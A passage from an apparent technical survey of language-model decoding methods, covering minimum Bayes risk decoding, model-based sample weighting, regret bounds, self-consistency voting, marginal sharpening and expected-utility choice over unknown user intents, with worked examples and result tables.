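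The order of the two texts in u(h, y) can also matter, because BLEU and COMET can give a different score when the candidate and the reference swap places. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, added the reverse comparison to the usual one and varied its weight in 12 translation tests. Giving it more weight steadily lowered the scores for BLEU and for chrF, a metric that matches short sequences of characters. The reverse comparison helped, up to a moderate weight, for BERTScore, which compares a language model's numerical representations of the words in two texts. The usual order therefore seems right for most of these metrics.

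### Weighting samples by the model's probabilities

Standard MBR decoding estimates how probable a text is by counting how often it appears among the samples. But a system that runs its own model can usually compute the text's probability exactly. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation*, proposed to use those probabilities instead. Their method, model-based MBR, removes duplicates from the pseudo-references and returns the candidate h that maximises

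Σ p(y | x) × u(h, y), summed over the distinct sampled texts y.

They give an example with five samples, which contain three different wordings of a sentence about honesty not being a crime.

| Opening words of the sampled text | Model probability | Times drawn | Model-based weight | Weight by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "But telling …" | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "However, telling …" | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
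| "But to tell …" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

By chance, the second text came up as often as the first, so counting gives them equal weight. The model-based weights restore the correct three-to-one ratio.

To compare the two sets of weights, Jinnai and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution q is from the model's distribution p:

KL(q, p) = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y)).

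It is 0.808 for counting and 0.693 for the model-based weights. They prove that no other set of weights on the sampled texts can have a lower divergence. The reason is short. Let c be the total model probability of the distinct sampled texts, which is 0.5 in the example, and let w(y) = p(y) / c be the model-based weights. For any weights q on those texts,

KL(q, p) = KL(q, w) + ln(1/c).

The last term is the same for every q, and KL(q, w) is zero only when q equals w. In tests on translation, summarisation and image captioning, counting needed about twice as many samples to reach the same divergence.

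A lower divergence does not guarantee a better choice of text. Jinnai and colleagues prove that the error in a candidate's expected utility is at most √(2 × KL) times the largest possible utility. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the error cannot exceed 1, so with model-based weights this bound is informative only when the samples cover more than about 61% of the model's probability. In Eikema and Aziz's 2020 study, 1,000 samples covered less than 10% of that probability for the German test sentences.

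When the samples cover so little of the distribution, model-based weighting also favours probable texts twice, because they are more likely to be sampled and then get more weight. If hardly any texts repeat, each text's average influence is roughly proportional to p(y | x)², as in the power distribution with α = 2. If one sampled text is a thousand times as probable as the rest, it gets nearly all the weight and the system will usually return it. This double counting disappears only when the samples cover most of the distribution.

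Jinnai and colleagues used BERTScore as the utility throughout. They also tested a version that multiplies each weight by a factor that grows with the text's length, because models tend to give short texts too much probability. The table shows some of their results with epsilon sampling. ROUGE-L scores a summary based on the longest sequence of words it shares with a reference.

| Task | Samples | Score | Counting | Model-based | Model-based, length-corrected |
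|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 4 | BLEU | 31.3 | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| German to English | 256 | BLEU | 35.8 | 35.9 | 35.8 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 64 | ROUGE-L | 35.9 | 35.5 | 36.2 |
| Image captions (MS COCO) | 64 | BLEU | 33.2 | 35.0 | 34.0 |
| Restaurant descriptions (E2E NLG) | 64 | BLEU | 22.3 | 16.1 | 22.0 |

Across 56 settings for translation into English, model-based weights beat counting in 43, and the length-corrected version beat it in 47. Most of the losses occurred with ancestral sampling. On the news summaries, the model-based method chose texts about 10% shorter than counting did, which probably explains its lower score. Jinnai and colleagues suggest that the large drop on restaurant descriptions occurred because the model's texts were too poor for MBR decoding to work properly.

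In translation, the advantage of model-based weighting nearly disappears with many samples. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, compared the two methods on English-to-German translation with 256 samples and five different utilities. The two methods never differed by more than 0.13 points on the metric used as the utility. Model-based weighting is therefore most useful when a system can draw only a few samples.

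### How far the chosen text can fall short

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, give an upper limit on how much expected utility is lost through the approximations. They define regret as the expected utility of the ideal text h* minus that of the returned text ĥ, both under the human distribution. In the example with four texts, if the model's probabilities match the human ones and the system returns A instead of B, the regret is 0.57 − 0.46 = 0.11.

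Write U for a text's expected utility under the human distribution, M for its expected utility under the model, and E for the estimate from n pseudo-references. The regret splits into five differences:

U(h*) − U(ĥ) = [U(h*) − M(h*)] + [M(h*) − E(h*)] + [E(h*) − E(ĥ)] + [E(ĥ) − M(ĥ)] + [M(ĥ) − U(ĥ)].

The system chose ĥ because it had the highest estimate, so E(h*) − E(ĥ) cannot be above zero. The differences between M and E come from sampling, and the differences between U and M come from the gap between the model and people. For utilities between 0 and 1, Ichihara and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

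regret ≤ 3 × √(ln(1/δ) / n) + (36 / n) × √(d × ln d) + 2W.

The first two terms are the sampling error. For large n, it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The number d comes from the assumption that each text can be represented as a list of d numbers, where d is at least four, such that the utility of two texts is the inner product of their lists. The inner product is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. The term with d is needed because the same samples both score the texts and determine which one wins, so a text can win by chance.

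W is the Wasserstein distance between the human and model distributions. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move between texts to make the two distributions match. Two texts are close if every candidate has a similar utility against both of them, and far apart otherwise.

In the example, suppose people would write A 60% of the time and B only 5%, while C and D keep their probabilities of 0.20 and 0.15. Turning the model's distribution into the human one requires moving 0.20 of probability from B to A. That amount is weighted by 0.9, the difference between A's utility if A is right (1) and if B is right (0.1). So W is 0.18, and the bound allows a regret of up to 0.36 even with unlimited samples. The actual regret would be 0.25, because MBR decoding would still return B, whose expected utility under the human distribution is 0.39, compared with 0.64 for A.

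Ohashi and colleagues found experimental support for the role of this distance. They represented each translation by its utilities against the candidates, and measured how far the human translation was from its 25 nearest neighbours among 100 pseudo-references. They then ranked six ways of drawing pseudo-references by this distance and by the quality of the resulting translations. The two rankings correlated at between 0.89 and 0.94 in the four translation directions. Six is a small number of methods to compare, but other explanations, such as the total probability that the samples cover, fit the results less well. When they averaged the distance over all 100 pseudo-references, the correlation fell to between 0.03 and 0.37. They suspect that a few outliers distort that average, and conclude that MBR decoding can work well even if some pseudo-references are unlike anything a person would write.

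The sampling part of the bound is very loose for realistic utilities. If each text is represented by 768 numbers, a common size for language models, and δ is 0.1, the term with d is about 26 at n = 100 pseudo-references, although the regret can never exceed 1. That term stays above 1 until n passes about 2,500, and the one-over-square-root term overtakes it only when n reaches around 320,000.

Measured gains level off faster than they would at the bound's rate. Soetedjo and colleagues held the number of candidates at 256 and increased the number of pseudo-references from 4 to 32 and then to 256. With chrF as both the utility and the evaluation metric, the score rose from 50.4 to 52.2 and then to 52.5. If regret fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pseudo-references, the second gain would be just over a third of the first. It was about a seventh with chrF and about an eighteenth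 with COMET.

The proof also assumes that the ideal text is among the candidates. If it is missing, E(h*) can be higher than E(ĥ), and the argument no longer holds. The bound therefore accounts for the error from sampled pseudo-references but not the error from a limited set of candidates. Ichihara and colleagues also show that if the system uses an imperfect substitute for the true utility, the bound gains a further term that does not shrink as the number of samples, n, grows.

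### The parallel bound for the most probable text

For maximum-probability decoding, Ichihara and colleagues define regret as the human probability of the text that people are most likely to write, minus the human probability of the text that the system returns. The system draws n samples and returns the one that comes up most often. With probability at least 1 − δ,

regret ≤ 6 × √(ln(1/δ) / n) + 2W.

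The two bounds have the same rate and distance term, but the square-root term is twice as large here. To compare them, Ichihara and colleagues consider a simplified model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data. They find that the bound for MBR decoding is smaller once n is large enough, and suggest that this may help explain why MBR decoding often does better in experiments.

The required n depends heavily on d. With δ at 0.1 and unlimited training data, the bounds cross at about 195 samples if d is 4 and about 180,000 if d is 768. MBR decoding outperforms beam search with a few hundred samples or fewer, so this comparison of the bounds is very unlikely to explain its advantage.

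A smaller bound for MBR decoding does not guarantee smaller regret. Ichihara and colleagues have not proved that either bound is tight, and two methods with quite different bounds can have the same actual error. In their simulation with 10,000 artificial outputs and d = 4, the regret of MBR decoding came close to its bound, but they did not intend this as evidence about real language tasks.

The two regrets also have different units, utility for the expected-utility rule and probability for maximum-probability decoding. If no translation has more than a 1% probability of being produced by a human, the regret of maximum-probability decoding cannot exceed 0.01 even when the system returns nonsense, so a small regret in probability is not evidence of a good translation.

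The most frequent sample is also a poor substitute for the output of beam search. For most of the Nepali test sentences in the 2020 study by Eikema and Aziz, all 1,000 samples were different, so none was more frequent than the others. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that their inner-product assumption excludes COMET, which computes its score in a more complicated way. Their guarantee for MBR decoding therefore does not apply to one of the most widely used utilities in translation.

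### Errors that cancel

The regret bound treats the utility as given. Kamigaito, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity Explains Inference Scaling Laws*, ask instead how well the average utility predicts a human rating. Let q be the quality that people would assign to a candidate, let sⱼ be its utility against pseudo-reference j, and let s̄ be the average of those utilities. Then

(q − s̄)² = average of (q − sⱼ)² − average of (s̄ − sⱼ)².

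They average both sides over all candidates. The first term on the right, which they call bias, measures how far the individual scores are from the human rating. The second, diversity, measures how much the scores differ from each other. Diversity is subtracted, so a high value seems to reduce the error.

Suppose people would rate a candidate 0.6, and three pseudo-references give it 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The bias and the diversity are both about 0.027, and the error is zero because the three scores average 0.6. Now suppose the scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The diversity is the same, but the bias rises to 0.037, leaving an error of 0.01. Three identical scores of 0.5 would also give an error of 0.01, with no diversity.

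Diversity therefore helps only when the individual errors partly cancel. If the scores spread out but their average stays the same, bias rises by exactly as much as diversity. Kamigaito and colleagues prove that the two quantities share a common term, which makes it hard to increase one without the other. They also prove that diversity must approach zero as bias does, because the scores cannot differ if every pseudo-reference gives the human rating.

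This may explain why unfiltered samples sometimes make good pseudo-references. Kamigaito and colleagues tested five methods of sampling pseudo-references on six datasets for translation, summarisation and image captioning, using 64 candidates and between 4 and 64 pseudo-references. Ancestral sampling had the highest bias on all but one dataset, yet it sometimes gave better results than the other methods because its scores were also more diverse. Beam search gave the least diverse pseudo-references, and the effect of this varied by dataset.

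Collecting human ratings for every candidate would have cost too much, so Kamigaito and colleagues approximated them with the metric's scores against human-written references. Their measure of bias therefore leaves out any fault that the metric shows with both human references and model samples. Squared error is also an imperfect measure of whether the final choice is right, because a utility that rates every candidate 0.2 too high has a large error but still gives the best candidate the highest score.

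Extra pseudo-references can stop helping because those that repeat information from earlier ones add little about which candidate is best. If the pseudo-references are independent once the right answer is fixed, another one never reduces the information about the best candidate, but it tends to add less than the one before. On image captions from the NoCaps dataset, going from 4 to 64 pseudo-references raised the BERTScore from 42.9 to 48.6, and more than two fifths of that gain came from the first four added.

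A system can vary the metric instead of the pseudo-references. Kamigaito and colleagues trained eight versions of each metric from different random starting points and averaged their scores. With 64 pseudo-references, this improved results by only 0.1 to 0.4 points over a single version. The eight versions learned from the same data, so they probably share many errors, which averaging cannot remove.

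## The case for adding up probability over reasoning paths and deciding on the answer

The reasoning a model writes often matters only for the answer it leads to, and the model could have reached the same answer through many other texts. Maximum-probability decoding scores each of these texts separately, so the answer's probability is split among them. MBR decoding gives a text credit for resembling other probable texts, but it requires choosing a measure of similarity. A third approach is to define what counts as the answer, add up the probability of all the texts that give the same answer, and choose the answer with the highest total.

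Write z for a reasoning path and a for a final answer. The total probability of the answer is

m(a | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(a | x, z), summed over all reasoning paths z.

This is the marginal distribution over answers. Under 0-1 loss, the best choice is its mode. MBR decoding makes the same choice if the utility is 1 for two texts with the same final answer and 0 for any other pair, because the expected utility of a text is then the total probability of all texts that share its answer.

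The argument assumes that the user cares only about the answer. A student who asks for an explanation also needs the reasoning to be right, so the reasoning path is part of the output.

### Summing over hidden paths in speech recognition

Speech engineers faced the same choice long before language models wrote out their reasoning. Many recognisers use a hidden Markov model, which represents a spoken sentence as a sequence of hidden states, one for each short slice of sound. The same words can go with many state sequences, because a speaker may hold a vowel for more slices or fewer. Nobody needs to know the states, so the recogniser should add up over them:

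p(words, sound) = p(words) × Σ p(states, sound | words), summed over all state sequences.

Most speech recognisers replace the sum with its largest term, which is called the Viterbi approximation. This used to save a lot of computation. Older language models predicted each word from only the last few, so a recogniser that followed single paths could merge partial sentences with the same recent words. Newer language models use the whole sentence so far, so merging reduces accuracy. Zhou, Schlüter and Ney (2020), in *Full-Sum Decoding for Hybrid HMM Based Speech Recognition Using LSTM Language Model*, point out that without merging, computing the full sum takes no more work than finding the maximum.

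The sum helped a little in tests on two sets of telephone conversations. When Zhou, Schlüter and Ney used it to choose the most probable sentence, the share of wrong words fell from 11.7% to 11.6% on one set and stayed at 11.5% on the other. When they instead chose each word by its total probability across sentences, the share fell to 11.4% and 11.3%. Recordings that were harder to recognise also benefited more than clear ones. On clear speech the model gave most of its probability to very few states, so the largest term was probably close to the whole sum. The sum should help more with reasoning paths, since there are usually so many ways to write out a solution that each has only a tiny share of its answer's probability.

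### Self-consistency

Adding up the probability of every reasoning path is infeasible, but sampling can estimate the total. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed the following procedure in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*.

1. Show the model some worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers.
2. Sample several responses to the question.
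3. Extract the final answer from each, such as the number after "The answer is".
4. Return the answer that occurs most often.

Each sample ends in answer a with probability m(a | x), so the share of samples that give a is an unbiased estimate of m(a | x). With enough samples, the vote returns the answer with the highest marginal probability. In the earlier arithmetic problem with five reasoning paths, a single sample gives the most likely answer, 15, 55% of the time. A vote among five samples, with ties broken at random, gives 15 about 69% of the time, and a vote among 40 does so about 96% of the time.

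The vote is useful only if the right answer tends to be the most common one. Wang, Wei and colleagues expected correct reasoning paths to reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones. One of their problems asks for the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. One sampled path subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25.

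They tested the method on the models of the time, with 40 samples per question. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

| Model | Greedy decoding | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1 | 27.7 |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 | 78.0 |

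Searching harder for the most probable text, by contrast, lowered UL2's accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. The model solved 23.6% of them with a beam of one, 19.3% with a beam of five and 16.1% with a beam of ten. A vote among ten samples solved 25.3%, while a vote among the ten outputs of beam search solved 21.2%. Wang, Wei and colleagues attributed the lower score to the lack of variety in the beam search outputs.

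Some of the votes for a winning answer can also come from samples with faulty reasoning. In one sample, PaLM correctly answered that Albany, Georgia is not the most populous Albany in the United States, but the populations it gave for the two Albanys were not quite right.

### Votes weighted by probability

A vote ignores how probable each sampled text is. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, give a formula that can take this into account. Each sampled text yᵢ gets a score s(yᵢ), and the system returns the answer with the highest total,

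Σ s(yᵢ), summed over the samples that give that answer.

If all samples have equal scores, this method is a majority vote. If no two samples give the same answer, it returns the highest-scoring sample, as best-of-N does.

Using the model's own probability as the score counts the same evidence twice, as in model-based MBR decoding, so a few very probable texts can outweigh many others. When Wang, Wei and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes on GSM8K by probability, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 59.9%, not far above greedy decoding. Using the average probability per token (a geometric mean) brought accuracy back to 74.1%, but only because these averages were so similar that the weights hardly mattered.

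Later work by Zenn and Geiping (2026), *When are likely answers right?*, explains why probability adds so little to a vote. They compared the probability of responses with their correctness on six benchmarks. Across the questions in a benchmark, more probable responses were usually right more often, most clearly on MATH500. But among 32 low-temperature responses to the same prompt, the correlation between probability and correctness averaged about zero on every benchmark except MATH500. Probability therefore seems to be a better guide to which questions a model can answer than to which of its responses to one question is right, and a vote has to choose among responses to one question. In their tests with Qwen3 models, plain voting mostly beat probability-weighted voting.

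Other signs of confidence have done no better. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tried seven ways of weighting votes, using signals such as response length and the model's judgement of its own answer. Each was compared with plain voting on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight samples per problem. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes agreed 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

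### When the commonest answer is wrong

If the model's most probable answer is wrong, drawing more samples won't correct it. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) splits the error of these methods into two parts. Estimation error comes from having too few samples and shrinks as more are drawn. Model error depends on the model's ability, so more samples don't reduce it.

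Whether a vote picks the right answer depends on how probability is spread over the wrong answers as well as on how probable the right one is. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.30. A vote over many samples will almost always pick it if 14 wrong answers have 0.05 each. But if one wrong answer has 0.40, the vote will almost always pick that one, even though a single random sample would be right 30% of the time.

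Voting often lowers the chance of a right answer on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) tested two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the largest gains on single questions (66 and 70 percentage points) exceeded the largest losses (47 and 46). Voting is therefore still the better choice for getting as many right answers as possible, but the small average rise combines large gains on some questions with large losses on others.

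This problem persists in models that reason at length, whose errors agree even more often. Qwen3 models can answer with or without written reasoning, so Althoubi compared the two modes within each model by measuring the probability that two randomly drawn wrong answers to the same problem are identical. On MATH500, reasoning raised this probability from 0.38 to 0.51 for the model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the one with 32 billion. It rose for both models on all five benchmarks tested. The increase remained when Althoubi used only problems that both modes often got wrong, so it was not entirely a side effect of reasoning solving the easier problems.

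Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, so there were fewer problems on which a vote could go wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out. On MATH500, going from one sample to eight closed about a quarter of the gap to perfect accuracy for both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

A better rule for choosing among the same samples could correct only some of the majority vote's errors. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 competition mathematics questions and drew 16 responses to each. The majority answer was right in 78.4% of cases. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses only 43% of the time.

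Ma and Zhang then drew eight further responses and replaced the majority answer if enough of them agreed on a different one. More reasoning from the same model rarely changed anything. Having the model write eight programs and running them worked better. With a threshold of six matching results, this corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 cases and made no right ones wrong. Using a more accurate second model corrected up to 9 per 100. But when the first model was the weakest of the three, a vote among the second model's eight responses alone was more accurate than combining the two models.

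### Answers that rarely match

Voting also requires a way to tell when answers match. A mathematics checker can recognise that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal, but two correct programs may differ in their variable names, loops and order of steps. In the worst case, 32 samples produce 32 different programs with one vote each.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, replace the vote with a sample from a sharpened distribution over answers. They raise the marginal probability m(a | x) to a power α above one and rescale. The power distribution instead sharpens the probability of complete texts, including the reasoning. As α grows, samples from marginal sharpening concentrate on the mode of m, which is the answer that self-consistency estimates.

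If α is a whole number K, m(a | x)^K is the probability that K independent reasoning paths all end in a. The procedure therefore samples K paths and writes one answer for all of them, token by token. For each possible next token, it multiplies the model's probabilities for that token after each of the K paths, so a token has a good chance of being chosen only if it is plausible after all of them. This only approximates the target, because it ignores how the choice of a token affects the rest of the answer. Using several groups of K paths can improve the approximation.

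The table shows the percentage of problems solved with Qwen3-1.7B. HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench are programming benchmarks, and the last row gives the range over two settings.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary sample | 80.6 | 72.2 | 22.7 |
| Power sampling | 76.2 | 71.3 | 23.4 |
| Majority vote, 32 samples | 92.0 | 75.6 | 22.9 |
| Marginal sharpening, 32 paths | 90.4–90.8 | 75.6–76.2 | 26.9–28.0 |

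Voting did best on mathematics for all three models that Arzhantsev and colleagues tested, and marginal sharpening did best on programming. The difference on HumanEval+ is only a single benchmark problem, but it is larger on LiveCodeBench. There, marginal sharpening raised Qwen3-8B's score from 30.9% to as much as 34.9%.

Marginal sharpening doesn't fully solve the matching problem, because the formula for m still treats two programs that differ only in a variable name as separate answers with separate probabilities. Its advantage over voting is probably that each reasoning path also counts partly toward programs the model didn't write after it. In a vote, each sample counts only toward the program it contains.

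### Sharpening the reasoning and the answer separately

*Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of sharpening but gives each its own exponent. As in the arithmetic problem with five reasoning paths, sharpening complete texts can favour an answer with less total support. The paper includes an example in which adding up first avoids this. Three reasoning paths with a probability of 0.2 each lead to answer *a*, and one path with a probability of 0.4 leads to answer *b*, so the totals are 0.6 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*. Squaring the path probabilities before adding them puts *b* ahead, with 0.16 against 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for *a*. Squaring the totals instead keeps *a* ahead, with 0.36 against 0.16.

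Decoupled Marginal Sharpening (DMS) raises the probability of each reasoning path to a power α_Z, adds up the support for each answer over the reweighted paths, and raises the result to a power α_A:

π(z | x) ∝ p(z | x)^α_Z

π(a | x) ∝ [Σ π(z | x) × p(a | x, z)]^α_A, summed over all reasoning paths z.

The system slightly favours likely reasoning, so that many different paths still contribute, and strongly favours well-supported answers.

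1. It writes 16 reasoning paths in parallel. From time to time, if a few paths hold most of the weight, it drops some of the others and continues from copies of the heavier ones.
2. It draws 32 candidate answers, each from a path picked according to its weight.
3. It computes the probability of every candidate after each of the 16 paths, and takes the weighted average as an estimate of the candidate's total support.
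4. It picks one candidate at random, with weights equal to this support raised to the power α_A − 1. The exponent is one lower because step 2 already draws answers in proportion to their support.

The reasoning exponents are close to 1, between 1.001 and 1.25, because reasoning paths are long. If the log-probabilities of two 2,000-token paths differ by 0.1 per token, one path is e²⁰⁰ times as probable as the other. An exponent of 1.005 multiplies that ratio by e, or about 2.7. An exponent of four would multiply it by e⁶⁰⁰, and the more probable path would get practically all the weight.

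Wang, Deng and colleagues tested three models on four benchmarks. These are the percentages solved with Qwen3-8B. AIME is a set of 60 problems from a mathematics competition for strong school students, and Power-SMC is a fast way of sampling from the power distribution.

| Method | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | HumanEval | AIME 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 71.7 | 50.7 | 83.7 | 55.6 |
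| Power-SMC | 75.5 | 50.3 | 86.0 | 47.2 |
| Marginal sharpening | 74.3 | 58.6 | 87.0 | 71.7 |
| DMS | **85.5** | **59.9** | **95.9** | **77.2** |

DMS had the highest average in all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, by between 0.3 and 10.1 percentage points. The smallest leads are well within the variation between runs. The comparison also favours DMS somewhat, because Wang, Deng and colleagues set its exponents separately for each model and benchmark but used an exponent of four for marginal sharpening throughout.

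Their own breakdown of the AIME result for Qwen3-8B suggests that sharpening the reasoning contributed little. With no sharpening (both exponents at one), the system solved 67.8%, about 12 points more than ordinary sampling. This version sets aside some tokens for the answer and makes the model answer when its reasoning reaches the length limit, which probably produces answers in responses that would otherwise end without one. Sharpening only the answers, with α_A = 4, raised the score to 77.2%. Sharpening both gave 74.4%, and splitting the paths into eight pairs and copying only within each pair, which keeps at least eight different beginnings, brought it back to 77.2%. Sharpening the reasoning improved the average candidate but lowered the share of problems with at least one correct candidate from 82.8% to 78.3%.

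Decision theory also gives a reason to return the answer with the most support instead of sampling one. If the probabilities are right and every wrong answer is equally bad, this is at least as good as sampling from any sharpened distribution. The answer exponent never changes which answer has the most support. With α_Z = 1, that answer would be the mode that self-consistency estimates. Wang, Deng and colleagues did not include majority voting in their comparison, and voting beat marginal sharpening on MATH500 in tests by Arzhantsev and colleagues. It is therefore unclear whether DMS improves on a simple vote when answers are easy to match.

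### Answers made of parts

Voting treats two answers as either the same or completely different, but many answers have several parts and can agree on only some of them. The method of Tomov and colleagues can account for partial agreement because it converts each response into a structure, such as a label, a set or a list of numbers, and uses a distance between structures as the loss. The best answer is the structure with the smallest average distance from the sampled ones, even if it is not among them.

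For single labels with 0-1 loss, the best answer is the mode, so the method reduces to a majority vote. For numbers, such as the star ratings that Lukasik and colleagues predicted, the best answer is the median or the mean.

For sets, a natural distance is the Hamming loss, the number of items that are in one set but not in the other. Let pₖ be the share of samples that contain item k. The expected loss of returning a set S is

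R(S) = Σ (1 − pₖ) over the items in S + Σ pₖ over the items left out.

Each item appears in exactly one of the two sums, so the system can decide on each separately, even if some items tend to occur together. Including item k adds 1 − pₖ to the expected loss, and leaving it out adds pₖ. This gives the earlier rule that the best set contains the items found in at least half of the samples.

Suppose someone asks which oceans border the United States, and five samples give {Pacific}, {Pacific}, {Pacific, Atlantic}, {Atlantic, Arctic} and {Pacific, Atlantic, Arctic}. The Pacific is in four of the five sets, the Atlantic in three and the Arctic in two.

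| Set returned | Loss from Pacific | Loss from Atlantic | Loss from Arctic | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {Pacific} | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| {Pacific, Atlantic} | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | **1.0** |
| {Pacific, Atlantic, Arctic} | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| {Atlantic, Arctic} | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Empty set | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

A majority vote over whole sets returns {Pacific}, the only set that occurs twice. The Hamming rule returns {Pacific, Atlantic}. This is closer to the truth but omits the Arctic Ocean, which borders Alaska, because too few samples include it.

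When three samples each named a different ocean in the earlier example, this rule returned an empty set because no ocean had a probability of at least one half. A different loss can prevent this. If omitting a correct item is three times as bad as including a wrong one, the system should include every item with a probability of at least one quarter. It would then list all three oceans.

A neural network can also turn a text into a point in space, called an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. Suppose every embedding is scaled to length one, and the distance between v and y is 1 − v·y, where v·y is their inner product. If μ is the average of the sampled embeddings, the expected loss of v is 1 − v·μ. This is smallest when v points in the same direction as μ, so the best point is μ divided by its length. For two samples at right angles, (1, 0) and (0, 1),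 the best point is about (0.71, 0.71). Its expected loss is 0.29, compared with 0.5 for either sample.

Sometimes the answer is itself a set of probabilities. One response might give tomorrow an 80% chance of sun, 15% of cloud and 5% of rain, and another 60%, 25% and 15%. Tomov and colleagues measure the loss with the KL divergence KL(y, q), where y stands for the right probabilities and q for the returned ones. If ȳ is the average of the sampled probabilities, the expected loss is

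R(q) = KL(ȳ, q) + a term that does not depend on q.

The divergence is zero only when q equals ȳ, so the best forecast is the average: 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain.

### From a structure back to a text

A rule that can return an answer found in none of the samples may return an impossible one. Suppose the question is which two teams played in a final, and three samples answer {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}. Each team appears in two of the three samples, so the Hamming rule returns all three teams. This set has an expected loss of 1, compared with 4/3 for any of the samples, but a final has only two teams. The bit-by-bit decoding rule had the same problem when it returned a string that was not a codeword. Avoiding this requires a structure that allows only valid answers, here sets of two teams.

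If the user wants prose, the system also has to turn the best point back into text. A set of oceans is easy to write out as a sentence, but an average embedding doesn't correspond to any sentence. When Tomov and colleagues needed an actual translation, they returned the sampled one closest to the best point, which limits the choice to the samples again. For summaries, they represented each text as a set of relations, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and kept those found in at least half of the samples. Someone then has to turn the relations into readable prose, perhaps with another language model, which can introduce new errors. Tomov and colleagues therefore recommend their method mainly for tasks where the structured answer is more useful than the wording.

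## The case for averaging over unknown intents, strategies and model weights

Voting on final answers and comparing sampled texts both treat the correct output as the unknown. But the unknown is often a fact about the world. A programmer who asks for a function may not have said what it should do with an empty file, and a tutor may not know whether a pupil needs a hint or a direct explanation. The broadest Bayesian position is that a system should average over everything it doesn't know, including things no output could express.

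Call each possibility a state, w. Let p(w | x) be its probability given the input x, and let u(y, w) be the utility of returning output y if w is the true state. The rule is to return

y* = the output y that maximises Σ u(y, w) × p(w | x), summed over all states w.

MBR decoding is the special case in which each state is a text that might be right. Self-consistency approximates the case in which each state is a final answer and an output gets credit only if its answer matches.

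Suppose a user writes "Please fix this spreadsheet" and could mean the broken formula, the messy layout or the outdated figures. Reply *a* repairs only the formula. Reply *b* repairs the formula and tidies the layout. Reply *g* gives general advice on spreadsheets.

| Reply | Formula (0.5) | Layout (0.3) | Figures (0.2) | Expected utility | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
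| *b* | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | **0.63** | 0.1 |
| *g* | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | **0.4** |

A system that bets on the most likely state returns *a*, which is useless half the time. A system that maximises expected utility returns *b*, whose expected utility is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.63. A system that guards against the worst case returns *g*. If the probabilities of the layout and the figures stay in a ratio of three to two, *a* has a higher expected utility than *b* only when the probability of the formula exceeds about 0.70.

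This form of the rule needs more inputs than MBR decoding. Somebody has to list the states, assign each a probability and rate every output in every state. A state missing from the list gets a probability of zero, however likely it is.

### Sampled programs as possible goals

One way to get the list of possible states and their probabilities is to sample from a language model. In *R-U-SURE?*, Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023) did this for code completion, where the unknown state is the finished program the programmer wants. A language model trained on code predicts how a file will continue, so they treated each sampled continuation as one possible goal.

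So far this is MBR decoding with pseudo-references, but the system also labels each token of its suggestion, which is the most probable sample, as SURE or UNSURE so that the programmer knows which parts to check. To score a labelled suggestion against a possible goal, the system aligns the two and works out which tokens the programmer would keep or delete.

| Label | Programmer keeps the token | Programmer deletes the token |
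|---|---|---|
| SURE | 1 | −1 |
| UNSURE | 0.7 | −0.3 |

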